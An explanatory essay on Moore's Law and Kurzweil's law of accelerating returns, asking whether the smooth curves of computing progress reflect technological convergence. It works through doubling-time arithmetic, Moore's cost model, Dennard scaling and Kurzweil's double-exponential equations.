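# Moore's Law, Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, and whether computing progress shows technological convergence

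## The claim and four ways to explain a smooth curve

Moore's Law is the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at a steady interval. Gordon Moore, then research director at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, put the interval at one year in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965). In 1975, by then at Intel, he changed it to two years. The inventor Ray Kurzweil claimed much more broadly in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) that computation per dollar has grown exponentially since about 1900, through five kinds of machine, of which the chip is the latest. He argued that progress speeds up because each generation of technology helps to build the next.

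Thousands of engineers produced these trends, in several countries and in competing firms that kept secrets, yet their combined output follows a regular curve. Kevin Kelly, a former editor of the magazine *Wired*, wrote in The Technium's *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?* that the line is as straight as if "a technological tyrant" had engineered it. That overstates the regularity, since the doubling time went from one year to two, but the regularity still needs explaining. Kurzweil also found it remarkable that "chaotic processes result in such smooth and predictable exponential trends."

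If separate groups reached the same rate of progress without agreeing on it, that is a striking case of technological convergence. A more ordinary explanation for a smooth curve is that the groups agreed on the rate, or that somebody drew the line through hand-picked points.

### Doubling times, logarithmic charts and S-curves

The doubling time of a quantity is how long it takes to double while growing at a constant percentage rate. For example, Kelly reports that the hard disk storage a dollar buys has grown by about 40% a year, a pattern called Kryder's Law after Mark Kryder of the disk maker Seagate. After one year a dollar buys 1.4 times as much storage, and after two years 1.4 × 1.4 = 1.96 times as much, so the doubling time is a little over two years. In general, if g is the yearly growth written as a fraction, the doubling time is ln 2 / ln(1 + g), which for g = 0.4 gives 2.06 years.

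Modest differences in doubling time lead to large differences in component counts over a decade. Moore's 1965 projection started from a chip with about 64 components. Doubling every year for ten years multiplies that by 1,024, giving roughly 65,000. Doubling every two years multiplies it by only 32, giving about 2,000.

Such growth is hard to read on an ordinary chart, because the early decades look flat and the last few years shoot off the top. On a logarithmic chart, equal distances up the vertical axis represent equal multiples, so the step from 64 to 128 is as tall as the step from 32,768 to 65,536. A quantity with a constant doubling time rises by the same distance in each doubling period, so it traces a straight line, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. If N = N₀ × 2^(t/T), where T is the doubling time, then log N = log N₀ + (log 2 / T) × t, which is the equation of a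 straight line in t. Kurzweil's line curves upward even on a logarithmic chart, because the growth rate in his data itself grows, a pattern called double exponential growth.

Misses look small on a logarithmic chart. In 1975 Intel was preparing a memory chip with some 32,000 components, about half the 65,000 Moore had forecast. The lithography engineer Chris Mack, in IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law*, counts the forecast as very nearly right. The chip fell one doubling short out of ten, which is a small gap on a logarithmic chart, but on an ordinary chart it sits at half the forecast height. In this literature, "smooth" means staying within a small multiple of the line over many doublings.

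Moore counted components on a chip, while Kurzweil measured price-performance, the computation that a unit of money buys, usually in calculations per second per $1,000 after removing inflation. A $2 million machine that performs a million calculations per second scores 500 on this scale, and a $1,000 machine of the same speed scores a million. The argument for this measure is that people buy computation and storage; as a speaker said in STVP's *Ray Kurzweil's Optimistic Prognosis for Technology* (2024), a talk at Stanford, "nobody buys transistors." Cleverer circuit design can raise price-performance without adding transistors, so one trend can slow while the other continues.

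Progress with a given method usually follows an S-curve: slow at first, then fast, then slow again as the method nears its limit. Railway track in the United States grew exponentially for decades in the nineteenth century and then levelled off at under 400,000 kilometres, but, as Kelly points out, Americans went on travelling further and further by road and air. A series of S-curves, each taking off as the last one flattens, can add up to one long exponential if the measure is broad enough to span them, such as distance travelled instead of track laid. Kurzweil's argument depends on this. He treats Moore's Law as one S-curve and expects another way of building computers, which he calls a "paradigm", to take over when it flattens. But people living through the early part of an S-curve have difficulty telling it from an exponential with no end, because the data look the same.

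### Convergence on an invention, a direction and a rate

Technological convergence here means that separate actors arrive at similar technology, or at similar rates of improvement, without copying or directing one another. Elsewhere the phrase can mean the merging of devices, as when one handset replaces a telephone and a camera. Economists also use it to mean that unrelated industries come to rely on the same production processes, a sense that goes back to Nathan Rosenberg's 1963 study of machine tools. *Technological change in ICT in light of ideas first learned* (Bresnahan, 2019) applies Rosenberg's idea to information technology.

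Moore also used the word in 1965, when he wrote that several approaches to miniaturising electronics had "converged so that each borrowed techniques from another." The definition above excludes such borrowing. Because borrowing is very common, anyone who claims convergence has to show that the parties did not simply learn from each other.

Convergence on an invention happens when two groups independently build much the same thing. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments and Robert Noyce of Fairchild both worked out how to put a whole circuit on one piece of semiconductor, but even their designs were only loosely alike. Kilby connected the parts with "flying wires", as Mack recounts, while Noyce laid aluminium over an insulating layer of oxide, which made the circuit a solid block.

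Groups can also converge on a direction of improvement without having the same device or timetable in mind. In 1964 executives from several chip companies made forecasts about their industry on a panel in New York. Patrick Haggerty of Texas Instruments expected it to produce 750 million logic gates a year in about a decade. Harry Knowles of Westinghouse expected 250,000 gates on a single wafer, the disc of silicon from which makers cut chips, and Lester Hogan of Motorola expected a finished wafer to cost $10. All of them foresaw more circuitry for less money, but they were far from agreeing on the rate. Moore, whose recollection Kelly quotes, later combined the forecasts and found that the whole industry's yearly output would need only 3,000 wafers and cost $30,000 to make.

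Convergence on a rate is the most demanding kind, and a smooth curve seems to show it. Kelly collected technologies whose performance was growing exponentially and found doubling times between 8 and 30 months. Kryder's explanation was that a new product takes one to two years to design, test and bring to market, and an engineer can deliver about a factor of two in that time. Kelly calls the range of doubling times narrow, but over ten years a doubling time of 30 months gives a 16-fold improvement, while one of 8 months gives nearly 33,000-fold.

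### Four explanations

The simplest possible explanation is shared incentives. Every chipmaker stood to gain from cheaper, denser chips and to lose customers by falling behind. Mack, who argues that "nothing about Moore's Law was inevitable", gives much of the credit to market incentives and the fear of falling behind. These incentives explain why chipmakers moved in the same direction, but not why they moved at the same rate. Mollick (2006), in *Establishing Moore's Law*, suggests a reason from the memory-chip market of around 1980. A firm that was late with a new generation of chips had to match prices that had already fallen. A firm that tried to leap ahead lost time on untried methods and so was late too. Firms therefore had reason to keep to the common pace. Still, incentives don't fully explain exponential improvement, because nearly every industry rewards improvement and most do not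 improve exponentially. Car makers, for example, would have liked to double fuel economy every two years but could not.

Coordination means that actors match their plans through a common target, roadmap, consortium or supplier. Chipmakers have a strong reason to coordinate because their factories depend on many outside firms for tools and materials, and those firms must start work long before the generation of chips that needs their products. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?*, the historian Cyrus Mody presents fellow historian David Brock's view that the industry's leading institutions in effect "legislated" Moore's Law, because a known target lets firms fit their work together without seeing each other's plans. *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (Lécuyer, 2020) describes a more deliberate effort, in which Moore and close associates promoted the law and set up the industry's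 technology roadmaps to direct the pace of suppliers Intel relied on. Carver Mead, the Caltech engineer who gave the law its name, said it was "really about people's belief system". Kelly objects that belief cannot be sufficient, because investors in batteries would also readily believe in a two-year doubling, yet batteries have not achieved one. His objection is fair if the claim is that belief alone is enough, but it does not apply to belief in a target that engineers have the means to hit.

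The smooth curve may come from the technology itself. For decades, making transistors smaller also made them faster and cheaper, and there was a lot of room to shrink them. Anyone who entered the field would have found the same improvements in roughly the same order. Kelly leans towards this explanation, arguing that the exponential trends in the collection all come from working at small scales, while aeroplanes and skyscrapers, whose energy needs grow with their size, show no similar trend. Kurzweil's feedback loop, in which today's computers help design tomorrow's, is also an explanation of this kind.

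The remaining possibility is that some of the smoothness comes from how the data were selected. Moore's 1975 chart contains no chips from 1965 to 1968. According to Mollick, this is because Moore could find no products from those years that came close to the technical limit. Including the chips that were sold then would have made the line look much less regular. Kurzweil plotted 49 "famous" machines, and according to steve.blog's *Transcending Moore's Law* (2009), which carries an updated version of the chart, each dot shows the best price-performance of its day. Plotting only the leaders is a legitimate way to show what the best machine of a given year could do, but it removes most of the scatter. The choice of measure can also make progress look smoother. Engineers have moved from components to transistors to transistors per dollar, and if people adopt a new measure whenever the old one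 slows, the law can never fail.

These explanations can all be true at once. Silicon may have allowed manufacturers to keep shrinking components profitably for a long time, rivals may have competed to do so, roadmaps may have coordinated suppliers, and the people drawing the charts may have left out machines that didn't fit the curve. But the explanations lead to different predictions about what happens when conditions change.

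| Explanation | Before anyone knew of the curve | When a roadmap ends | When spending changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared incentives | Steady improvement wherever buyers pay for it | Little change while rivals still compete | The pace changes too |
| Coordination | Uneven progress, with firms out of step | Progress becomes uneven | Little change unless the target moves |
| Opportunities built into the technology | The same steady progress | No change | No change on a strict version; on a looser one the pace shifts but the limit does not |
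| Selection of data | A smooth line only through machines that someone chose later | No particular effect | No particular effect |

Selection has its own test, which is to put the missing machines back and see whether the line survives.

Magnetic storage began to improve exponentially in 1956, nearly a decade before Moore's paper. When the biophysicist Rob Carlson first published curves for the falling cost of DNA sequencing, reviewers replied that they knew of no evidence for an exponential fall. Kelly takes such cases to show that the trends originate in the technology. They count against the idea that people keep to a curve only because they know about it, but shared incentives would produce an unnoticed curve just as readily. Curves that people look for afterwards are also the most open to selection bias. Kelly acknowledges that the collection consists of exponentials found by searching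 for them, and that most technical progress is not exponential.

The evidence on spending fits the strict version of built-in opportunity less well. For decades IBM improved the density of its hard disks by about 25% a year, doubling it roughly every three years, which was enough to protect its profits. Smaller rivals then began improving faster. Around 1990 IBM raised its target to 60%, everyone spent more on research, and by the late 1990s density was growing by more than 100% a year. Larry Roberts, a designer of the early internet, gave Kelly a similar example from telecommunications: the cost of moving data halved every 79 months until American deregulation in about 1993, and every 12 months afterwards. New fibre-optic equipment arrived in the same period, so the change was not all due to deregulation. Kelly accepts that money and law affect the rate of improvement, and defends only the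 looser view that a long run of improvement was possible at some speed.

### What a forecaster has to know

In 1953 the US Air Force plotted the speed records of aircraft and extended the line, which implied that machines could reach orbital speed within four years. Hardly anyone believed this, but the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957. Although the extrapolation was right, it depended on governments choosing to pay for rockets, which the chart did not show.

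Extrapolations of computing progress depend on similar hidden conditions, which vary with the cause of the trend. If shared incentives kept the curve going, it should last as long as customers want more computation and rival firms can afford the next step. Mody notes that if the market for microprocessors disappeared, firms would lack both the capital and the incentive to continue. If coordination mattered most, the trend could break because a key supplier fell behind or firms stopped planning to a common date, even if demand were strong and the physics still favourable. If the cause was the technology's built-in room for improvement, the key condition is how far it remains from its physical limit. Extra money would then make the S-curve flatten sooner, unless another way of building computers is ready.

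Selection is different, because it gives no reason to expect the trend to continue. It also implies that later data will look rougher than earlier data, since nobody can pick data points from years that have not happened. Moore's 1965 projection does fairly well by this standard, because he published it in advance and the industry came within a factor of two of it ten years later. In 2001, Kurzweil drew most of his curve through machines that already existed, so only the years since then can test it in the same way.

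## What Moore's Law says and why shrinking paid

Moore's 1965 forecast was an argument about cost. *Electronics* magazine had asked him to predict the next ten years in semiconductor components. The armed forces bought most integrated circuits at the time. Other customers could build the same circuit from separate parts for less, and they doubted that chipmakers could supply enough integrated circuits. Makers of single transistors were getting yields (the share of devices that work) of 10 to 20%. In *Moore's Law at 40* (2006), Moore recalled sceptics reasoning that, at a 20% yield, a circuit of eight transistors would work with probability 0.2⁸, or about three times in a million.

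That calculation was already out of date by 1965, because ordinary integrated circuits by then had yields comparable to those of single devices. Moore wanted to persuade readers that integration would become the cheapest way to buy electronics.

### The cheapest number of components

Adding components to a chip makes each of them cheaper, up to a point. Packaging a simple chip cost far more than the silicon inside it, so a chip with twenty components cost little more to make than one with ten, and each component cost about half as much. But each extra component also made a failure more likely, and a single bad component could ruin the chip. Past a certain number, the cost of the scrapped chips outweighed the saving. Moore estimated in 1965 that the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per chip. He expected that number to reach about 1,000 by 1970, with each component costing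 a tenth as much to make.

A toy model, much simpler than a real factory, shows where the minimum comes from. Let C be the cost of making and packaging one chip, whether or not it works, and let n be the number of components on it. Suppose each component has a small chance d of a fatal defect, independently of the rest. The share of chips that work is then about exp(−dn), so a maker has to pay for exp(dn) chips to get one good one, and

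cost per working component = C × exp(dn) / n.

The logarithm of this cost is ln C + dn − ln n. Its slope in n is d − 1/n, which is negative below n = 1/d and positive above it, so the cost is lowest at 1/d components.

If one component in 50 is defective, d is 0.02 and the cost per component is lowest, at 0.054C, when a chip has 50 components. With 10 components, the cost rises to 0.122C each because too few share the package. With 200, it rises to 0.273C because fewer than one chip in 50 works. Even at the optimum, the yield is only 1/e, or 37%, so minimizing cost in this model means discarding nearly two thirds of the chips. The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore* traces a similar breakdown of the curve, into yield and the cost per component if every chip worked, to an earlier paper by Harry Knowles of Westinghouse.

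Halving d doubles the optimum to 100 components and halves the lowest cost per component. Halving d every year for ten years raises the optimum from 50 to 51,200. Moore's figure of 65,000 is higher because his line started from about 64 components. The model also somewhat underestimates the cost of chips. With C fixed, a twentyfold rise in the optimum would cut the cost per component to a twentieth. Moore expected it to fall only to a tenth by 1970, which implies that the cost of a working chip would double.

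The defect rate d can fall because the factory gets cleaner or because components get smaller, which makes each one less likely to be hit by a speck of dust. Moore's 1965 forecast required only a cleaner factory. A transistor already fit in a square two thousandths of an inch across, so 65,000 components would take up about a quarter of a square inch, and wafers were usually an inch or more in diameter. Moore saw no fundamental obstacle to better yields and wrote, "Only the engineering effort is needed." His argument explains why chipmakers would add components as defects became rarer, but not how fast defects would become rarer.

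Moore estimated the rate of doubling from past chips. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he first plotted the trend in an internal Fairchild paper, using five data points from 1959 to 1964. The published chart ran from a single transistor in 1959 to a device with about 60 components that was still in Fairchild's laboratory. That growth amounted to six doublings in six years, or one a year.

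Tuomi, in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, points out that this joins two different arguments, one about the chip that is cheapest per component and one about the chips that companies had made. Moore estimated that the cost per component was lowest at about 10 components per chip in 1962 and 50 in 1965, which is a doubling every 15 or 16 months. Extending that rate to 1975 gives roughly 11,000 components, not the 65,000 he forecast. Moore (1995), in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, explained that he had treated the two as the same because costs rose so steeply beyond the minimum that the most complex chip on sale could not be much more complex than the cheapest one.

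### Why the doubling time went from one year to two

Ten years later, in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) examined where the growth had come from. Doubling every year from 1959 to 1975 multiplies the component count by 2¹⁶, or about 65,000, and he divided this growth among three causes. Their contributions are easier to compare as numbers of doublings than as multiples, because doublings can be added.

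| Source of growth, 1959–1975 | Multiple | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | about 20 | 4.3 |
| Finer lines, so more components per unit of area | about 32 | 5.0 |
| "Circuit and device cleverness" | about 100 | 6.6 |
| Together | about 64,000 | 16 |

Manufacturers reduced the density of defects, which let them make larger chips without losing too many. Lines also shrank from about 25 micrometres in 1961 to 5 in 1975, and because components shrink in both directions, their area falls with the square of the line width. Moore attributed the rest of the increase in components per chip to "cleverness". Engineers had learned to isolate components from one another in less space and to put working parts where there had been gaps and wiring.

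Moore attributed to cleverness whatever growth larger chips and finer lines didn't explain, so any error in the total changes cleverness's share. Tuomi found such an error. The last chip on Moore's chart stored 16,384 bits. Moore plotted it at roughly 32,000 components but used 64,000 in his calculation. Using 32,000 reduces the contribution of cleverness from about 100-fold to 50-fold, which is still more than that of either larger chips or finer lines, though not by much.

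Moore concluded from the same chip that cleverness was nearly exhausted. The chip was a charge-coupled device (CCD), a kind of memory that passes packets of charge along a row of closely spaced electrodes and needs no electrical contacts inside the array. This left so little wasted space that Moore thought better packing could add at most another factor of four. Further growth would have to come from larger chips and narrower lines. These two changes had contributed 9.3 doublings in 16 years, or one every 21 months. Moore did not trust the data to that precision, so he treated cleverness as half of all past progress and forecast a doubling every two years.

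Moore predicted the new rate almost correctly but expected it to start too late. He thought annual doubling would fade out only around 1980, because he knew that Intel was working on CCD memories of 64,000 and 256,000 bits. "I knew too much," he wrote in 2006. Alpha particles from the packaging material turned out to erase bits in CCDs, and Intel never sold the larger ones. The slowdown began immediately instead of around 1980. Doubling every two years from 32,000 components gives about a million by 1985, whereas Moore had forecast several million.

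Chipmakers had as much reason to add components after 1975 as before, yet the rate halved when they ran out of empty space on the chip to fill. Incentives alone cannot explain this slowdown, but the limits of the technology can. The straight line of the early years was also the product of three trends with different causes, one of which stopped, so progress was less uniform than it looked.

### From the cheapest chip to the most complex one

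In 1965 Moore forecast the number of components on the chip with the lowest cost per component. In 1975 he plotted the most complex chips on the market, without announcing the change. By then, the assumption that the most complex chips were also the cheapest per component was failing. The CCD memory went out of production within months, so it was probably not the cheapest chip per component, while Intel's 8080 processor of the same period had only 4,500 transistors.

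Moore (1979) made the new meaning explicit in *Are We Really Ready for VLSI2?*, calling the curve an "envelope", a boundary that the most complex chips reached and most others fell well below. Few of Intel's own products from 1977 and 1978 came close to it. Tuomi puts some of them at a hundredth or even a thousandth of the components the curve allowed.

Moore also explained the gap in his chart between 1965 and 1968. Factories could have made more complex chips in those years, but nobody could work out what such chips should do. When engineers divided a computer into larger blocks, each block needed more connecting leads than the packages of the day could hold, and each was useful for only one job. Moore remembered discussions about designing, making and testing several hundred new types of chip every week, in batches of 10 to 100. The industry solved the problem by finding other products.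 Four chips with 40 pins each were enough for a pocket calculator, and people bought calculators in large numbers. Memory was an even better product for complex chips, because every computer needs it and its design repeats one small cell.

The missing years weaken the idea that component counts rose steadily regardless of demand. The number of components a factory could put on a chip did rise steadily, but whether a chip that complex reached the market depended on someone finding a use for it.

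Design costs also undermined the original argument. In the toy model C stays the same however many components the chip has, which was a fair approximation when packaging dominated. By 1979 Moore had found that the labour needed to define, design and lay out a complex chip doubled every two and two-thirds years. With wages and other costs rising by 10% a year, the cost of designing a chip doubled about every two years, as fast as the component count, so design cost per component stayed constant while manufacturing cost per component kept falling. Only a chip that sold in very large numbers could spread the design cost thinly enough, which again favoured memory and processors.

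Most readers never saw these qualifications. Mollick traces the popular version of the law to two articles that Robert Noyce, Moore's co-founder at Intel, published in 1977 in *Science* and *Scientific American*. Noyce reprinted Moore's 1975 chart. Moore's label referred to "complex integrated circuits", but the one in *Science* read "circuit complexity", which made a curve showing the upper limit look like the history of chips in general.

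In an interview quoted by The Chip Letter, Moore attributed the best-known doubling time, 18 months, to Dave House, a colleague at Intel. House reasoned that the number of transistors was doubling every two years while the transistors were also getting faster, so computer performance would double every 18 months. The difference between the two rates implies a speed gain of about 12% a year. People then applied House's performance figure to Moore's count of components. Tuomi found the mistake on Intel's website in 2002, and in the 2001 edition of the industry's technology roadmap, which nevertheless based its near-term processor forecasts on a doubling time of three years. Doubling every 18 months gives a 100-fold increase over a decade, compared with a tenfold increase from doubling every three years.

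### Two tests of the transistor counts

Mollick concludes from this history that Moore's Law is several laws that replaced one another. The 1965 version concerned the cheapest way to compete with separate parts. The 1975 version was based on progress in chip size and line width. From the late 1970s, people applied the name to memory chip density, and later also to the transistor counts and speeds of processors. Each new version took over as the industry moved to a new kind of product, so the law as a whole never seemed to fail.

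Moore deserves some credit for publishing the two-year rate before the slowdown showed in the data, which makes it a forecast rather than a later correction. Mollick grants this but adds that Moore had seen Intel's unreleased products. The later versions are weaker as forecasts because people chose the doubling time after seeing the trend.

To measure the memory version, Mollick plotted 43 chips from five generations of DRAM, the standard main memory of computers, with dates from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s. The fitted curve for density rose by 31% a year, which he equates with a doubling about every 26 months, and it accounted for 76% of the variation. The two rates agree only if the 31% is compounded continuously, in which case density grows by 36% over a year and doubles in just under 27 months. With annual compounding, doubling would take 31 months.

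The fit is good, but it leaves about a quarter of the variation unexplained. It also uses transistors per square millimetre, whereas Moore counted components on the whole chip. Chips were still getting larger, so the count per chip would have risen faster than the density. A doubling time of 26 months for density is therefore compatible with a shorter one for the count per chip.

Tuomi tested the popular version of Moore's Law, a doubling every 18 months, against Intel's processors. The 4004 of 1971 had 2,250 transistors and the Pentium 4 of 2000 had 42 million. At that rate, the count would have reached about 1.5 billion by 2000, about 35 times the actual number. Doubling every two years gives 52 million, which is quite close.

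Transistor counts grew much less regularly between those two chips. In Tuomi's fitted trends, the count doubled about every 22 months in the first decade of processors, every 33 months after the 80386 appeared, and every 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II families. The Pentium II of 1997 had well under half the transistors that a two-year doubling would have given. Intel then caught up partly by moving memory onto the processor chip. In 1998 the Celeron went from 7.5 million transistors to 19 million within a few months because the new version included memory that had previously been on separate chips or left out. Customers got a better product, but little of the increase came from progress in making transistors.

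Tuomi says of Moore's Law, "It never was valid." The evidence rules out a doubling time of 18 months and shows that two years was an average over long periods of uneven progress. It is weaker evidence against what Moore wrote in 1975, because he was describing the most complex chip of any kind, and processors had far fewer transistors than memory chips. Tuomi's chart also includes all of Intel's processors up to the Pentium III and Celeron, including cheaper variants, which makes the trend lower than it was for the best chips.

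Both tests depend on how one dates a chip. The 16-kilobit DRAM was available in 1976, but Tuomi notes that it might belong in 1983 if the date should reflect shipping volume and the lowest production cost. At a doubling every two years, that seven-year difference amounts to a factor of 11. The later date is arguably closer to Moore's original definition, which was about the cheapest chip, but most charts use the date of introduction or do not specify which date they use. A chartmaker who mixes the two kinds of date can make the points fit the trend line.

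### Why smaller also meant faster

Moore's 1965 forecast could have come true without smaller transistors, but the industry soon had strong reasons to shrink them. One was the price of silicon. Moore liked to say that chipmakers sold real estate, and in 2006 he estimated that the price had stayed at around a billion dollars an acre, or about 25 cents per square millimetre, for as long as he had been in the business. At a constant price per area, fitting twice as many transistors into the same area halves the price of each.

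Shrinking transistors could still have made chips overheat, because every transistor uses power when it switches and twice as many would be switching in the same space. Moore wrote in 1965 that a smaller structure could run faster "for the same power per unit area", but explained this only briefly. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974) worked out the rule now called Dennard scaling in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET’s with Very Small Physical Dimensions*. A MOSFET is the type of transistor in most modern chips. It has a gate, separated from the silicon by a thin insulating layer, and the voltage on the gate switches a current on or off in the channel beneath.

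In Dennard scaling, chipmakers divide the transistor's voltages and all its dimensions, including the thickness of the insulator, by the same factor, κ. They also multiply by κ the concentration of dopants, the impurity atoms that control how silicon conducts. The electric fields inside the transistor stay the same strength because a field is voltage divided by distance, and both shrink equally. The National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012) gives 1.4 as the typical κ for one process generation, or step in manufacturing technology.

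| Quantity | Multiplied by | With κ = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Length, width, insulator thickness | 1/κ | 0.71 |
| Voltage and current | 1/κ | 0.71 |
| Capacitance | 1/κ | 0.71 |
| Switching delay | 1/κ | 0.71 |
| Area of a circuit | 1/κ² | 0.51 |
| Power used by a circuit | 1/κ² | 0.51 |
| Power per unit of area | 1 | 1 |

The lower rows follow from the upper ones. Capacitance is the charge a part stores per volt. It is proportional to area divided by insulator thickness, so it changes by (1/κ²) ÷ (1/κ) = 1/κ. The switching delay is the time needed to charge that capacitance, which is capacitance times voltage divided by current. This also changes by 1/κ, so the transistor switches faster. Power is voltage times current, so it changes by 1/κ². Area shrinks by the same factor, so the power per unit of area does not change.

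With κ = 1.4, each generation therefore put twice as many transistors in the same space and let them run 40% faster, with no more heat to remove. Engineers usually have to give up one benefit to get another, but as Moore put it in 1995, "By making things smaller, everything gets better simultaneously."

Dennard and colleagues tested the rule by building a conventional transistor with an insulator 1,000 ångströms thick and a version scaled down by κ = 5, with a 200-ångström insulator (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). When they divided the voltage and current scales by five for the smaller device, its curves looked much like those of the larger one. More accurate measurements showed that charge moved about 10% less readily through the smaller device's more heavily doped silicon, so the scaling was close but not exact.

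Dennard scaling keeps power per unit of area constant only if the voltage falls as the transistors shrink. The power of a switching circuit is proportional to its capacitance, its clock rate and the square of its voltage. If a manufacturer shrinks the transistors and speeds up the clock but leaves the voltage alone, power per unit of area rises by κ², doubling with every generation. The industry followed Dennard scaling in its general direction, but not in every chip. Manufacturers held the supply at 5 volts through the late 1980s and early 1990s to suit the rest of the system, and power densities grew.

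The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore’s law* (2026) argues that without Dennard scaling, heat would have stopped the growth in transistor counts. This is convincing for the decades when chips gained transistors and speed together. But the scaling was not strictly necessary, because transistor counts kept rising after it stopped around 2007.

The 1974 paper already identified parts of the chip that would not scale. A wire that shrinks in every direction has a higher resistance, so signals take as long to travel along it even though the transistors at each end are faster. The current per unit of cross-section also rises by a factor of κ, which makes the wire less reliable. Dennard and colleagues suggested widening the main power lines to get around this.

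Leakage was harder to avoid. A transistor that is switched off still leaks a little current. This current falls by a fixed proportion with each step down in gate voltage below the threshold at which the transistor turns on. The size of the step depends on temperature and does not shrink with the device. Lowering the threshold in line with the other voltages therefore leaves fewer steps between on and off, and leakage grows exponentially. Cooling the chip in proportion would shrink the steps to match, but Dennard and colleagues wanted transistors that worked at room temperature, so they accepted that this behaviour would not scale.

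## Kurzweil's generalisation and its mathematics

Leakage and slow wires limit how far chipmakers can shrink one kind of transistor. Kurzweil expected such limits. In 2001 he predicted that Moore's Law would end by 2019, when transistor features would be only a few atoms wide, but that computation per dollar would keep growing. He based his prediction of continued growth on a chart of computing machines that starts long before the first chip.

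### Five paradigms on one chart

The 49 machines on Kurzweil's chart come from across the twentieth century. The earliest are electromechanical calculators like those the US Census used in 1890 and 1900. Machines built from relays (switches worked by electromagnets) come next, then vacuum-tube computers such as the one that predicted Eisenhower's election for CBS. Computers with separate transistors follow, and then ones with integrated circuits, the fifth paradigm.

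Transistor counts cannot measure progress back to 1900, because the early machines had no transistors. Kurzweil also thought them too narrow a measure for chips, because designers had learned to start one instruction before the last had finished, run several at once and keep frequently used data close to the processor. Price-performance includes these gains and any reduction in manufacturing cost, but the result depends on how one converts an adding machine's work into instructions per second.

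Kurzweil took the chart's upward bend to mean that the doubling time was shrinking, from three years between 1910 and 1950 to two years between 1950 and 1966 and one year by 2001. *What Next?*, a 1999 paper on research goals for computing, also describes three stages of growth, but gives a doubling time of seven years for the period before transistors.

Kurzweil attributed slightly too much of the latest growth rate in computing power to shrinking transistors. He reasoned that chips gained twice the transistors and twice the speed every two years, because electrons have less distance to travel in a smaller circuit. That would quadruple computing power in two years, or double it every year. Under Dennard scaling, however, transistors packed twice as densely run only 1.4 times as fast, so computing power grows 2.8-fold in two years and doubles every 16 months. The rest of the annual doubling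 has to come from other sources, such as better processor design or cheaper manufacture.

### Better tools, more money and the next paradigm

In a talk on the website Edge, Kurzweil illustrated how each generation of technology helps build the next. Engineers designed the first computers with pencil and paper and assembled them with screwdrivers and wire. Half a century later, designers chose some high-level parameters and computers worked out twelve levels of intermediate design, so the next computer arrived sooner.

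As computation gets cheaper, people also spend more on developing it, and Kurzweil holds that this raises the growth rate itself. This explanation relies on shared incentives. *Law of Accelerating Returns*, an online index of passages from books, includes one from 2005 in which Kurzweil calls "the economic imperative of a competitive marketplace" the primary force behind the law. Tens of thousands of projects, each with its own commercial justification, together produce the trend without anyone directing them. If that is right, the curve shows convergence on a rate of progress.

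Kurzweil's third mechanism is the succession of paradigms. Engineers kept shrinking vacuum tubes until the vacuum inside could no longer be maintained. By then transistors were already used in radios and other niche products, so computer makers switched to them. Kurzweil adds that when people expect a paradigm to end, they put more effort into researching its successor. This account is plausible for the transistor, which already had other markets, but it does not guarantee that a substitute will be ready next time.

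Succession by itself does not produce an exponential either. Suppose each paradigm multiplies price-performance by a factor F over T years before the next takes over. Average growth is then (ln F)/T a year. The long curve is exponential only if that ratio stays the same, and the growth rate rises only if paradigms get shorter or deliver larger gains. Kurzweil claimed that the time between paradigm shifts, across technology in general, was halving every decade. Computing does not fit this claim well. By his dates, the integrated circuit would last about sixty years from 1958, nearly as long as the four earlier paradigms together. In a 1999 passage he called that "a rather long period of time for a paradigm nowadays." The acceleration on his chart since the 1960s therefore happened within one paradigm, not through faster succession.

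Kurzweil applies the law to far more than computers, including chemistry after the Big Bang and the evolution of brains. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) describes how a reflection on hardware grew into a theory of the universe's purpose. But Kurzweil's mathematical model has variables only for computing power, knowledge of how to build computers, money and time.

### From an exponential to a double exponential

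Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, set out the model in an appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005). V is computing power per unit of cost, W is the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers, and t is time. The constants c₁ and c₂ are positive. Two assumptions define the simplest version:

V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

The first equation makes computing power proportional to knowledge, and the second makes knowledge accumulate at a rate proportional to computing power. Substituting one into the other gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W. Dividing by W and integrating gives ln W = c₁c₂t + ln W₀, where W₀ is knowledge at time zero, so

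W = W₀ exp(c₁c₂t).

Since V is c₁ times W, it also grows exponentially, with a constant doubling time of ln 2/(c₁c₂). The feedback loop alone therefore produces a straight line on a logarithmic chart, and Kurzweil needed something else to make the line curve.

He added the resources that society devotes to computation, N, and assumed that they grow exponentially: N = c₃ exp(c₄t). Knowledge now accumulates in proportion to the amount of computing power per unit of cost multiplied by the resources spent, so dW/dt = c₂NV. Substituting for N and V gives

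dW/dt = c₁c₂c₃ exp(c₄t) W.

Dividing by W and integrating from time zero gives

ln(W/W₀) = (c₁c₂c₃/c₄) × (exp(c₄t) − 1),

W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄) × (exp(c₄t) − 1)].

This is a double exponential, because the exponent is itself an exponential function of time. The growth rate of W is c₁c₂c₃ exp(c₄t), which grows by a constant percentage each year.

Kurzweil had set up the same equations in his 2001 essay but solved them incorrectly. His final expression is V = Ca × (Cb^(Cc × t))^(Cd × t), where Ca, Cb, Cc and Cd are constants. Raising a power to a power multiplies the exponents, so this equals Ca × Cb^(Cc × Cd × t²), an exponential of t squared. Its growth rate rises by a fixed amount each year rather than a fixed percentage. The expression would be correct if resources grew linearly, because dW/dt = ktW gives W = W₀ exp(kt²/2).

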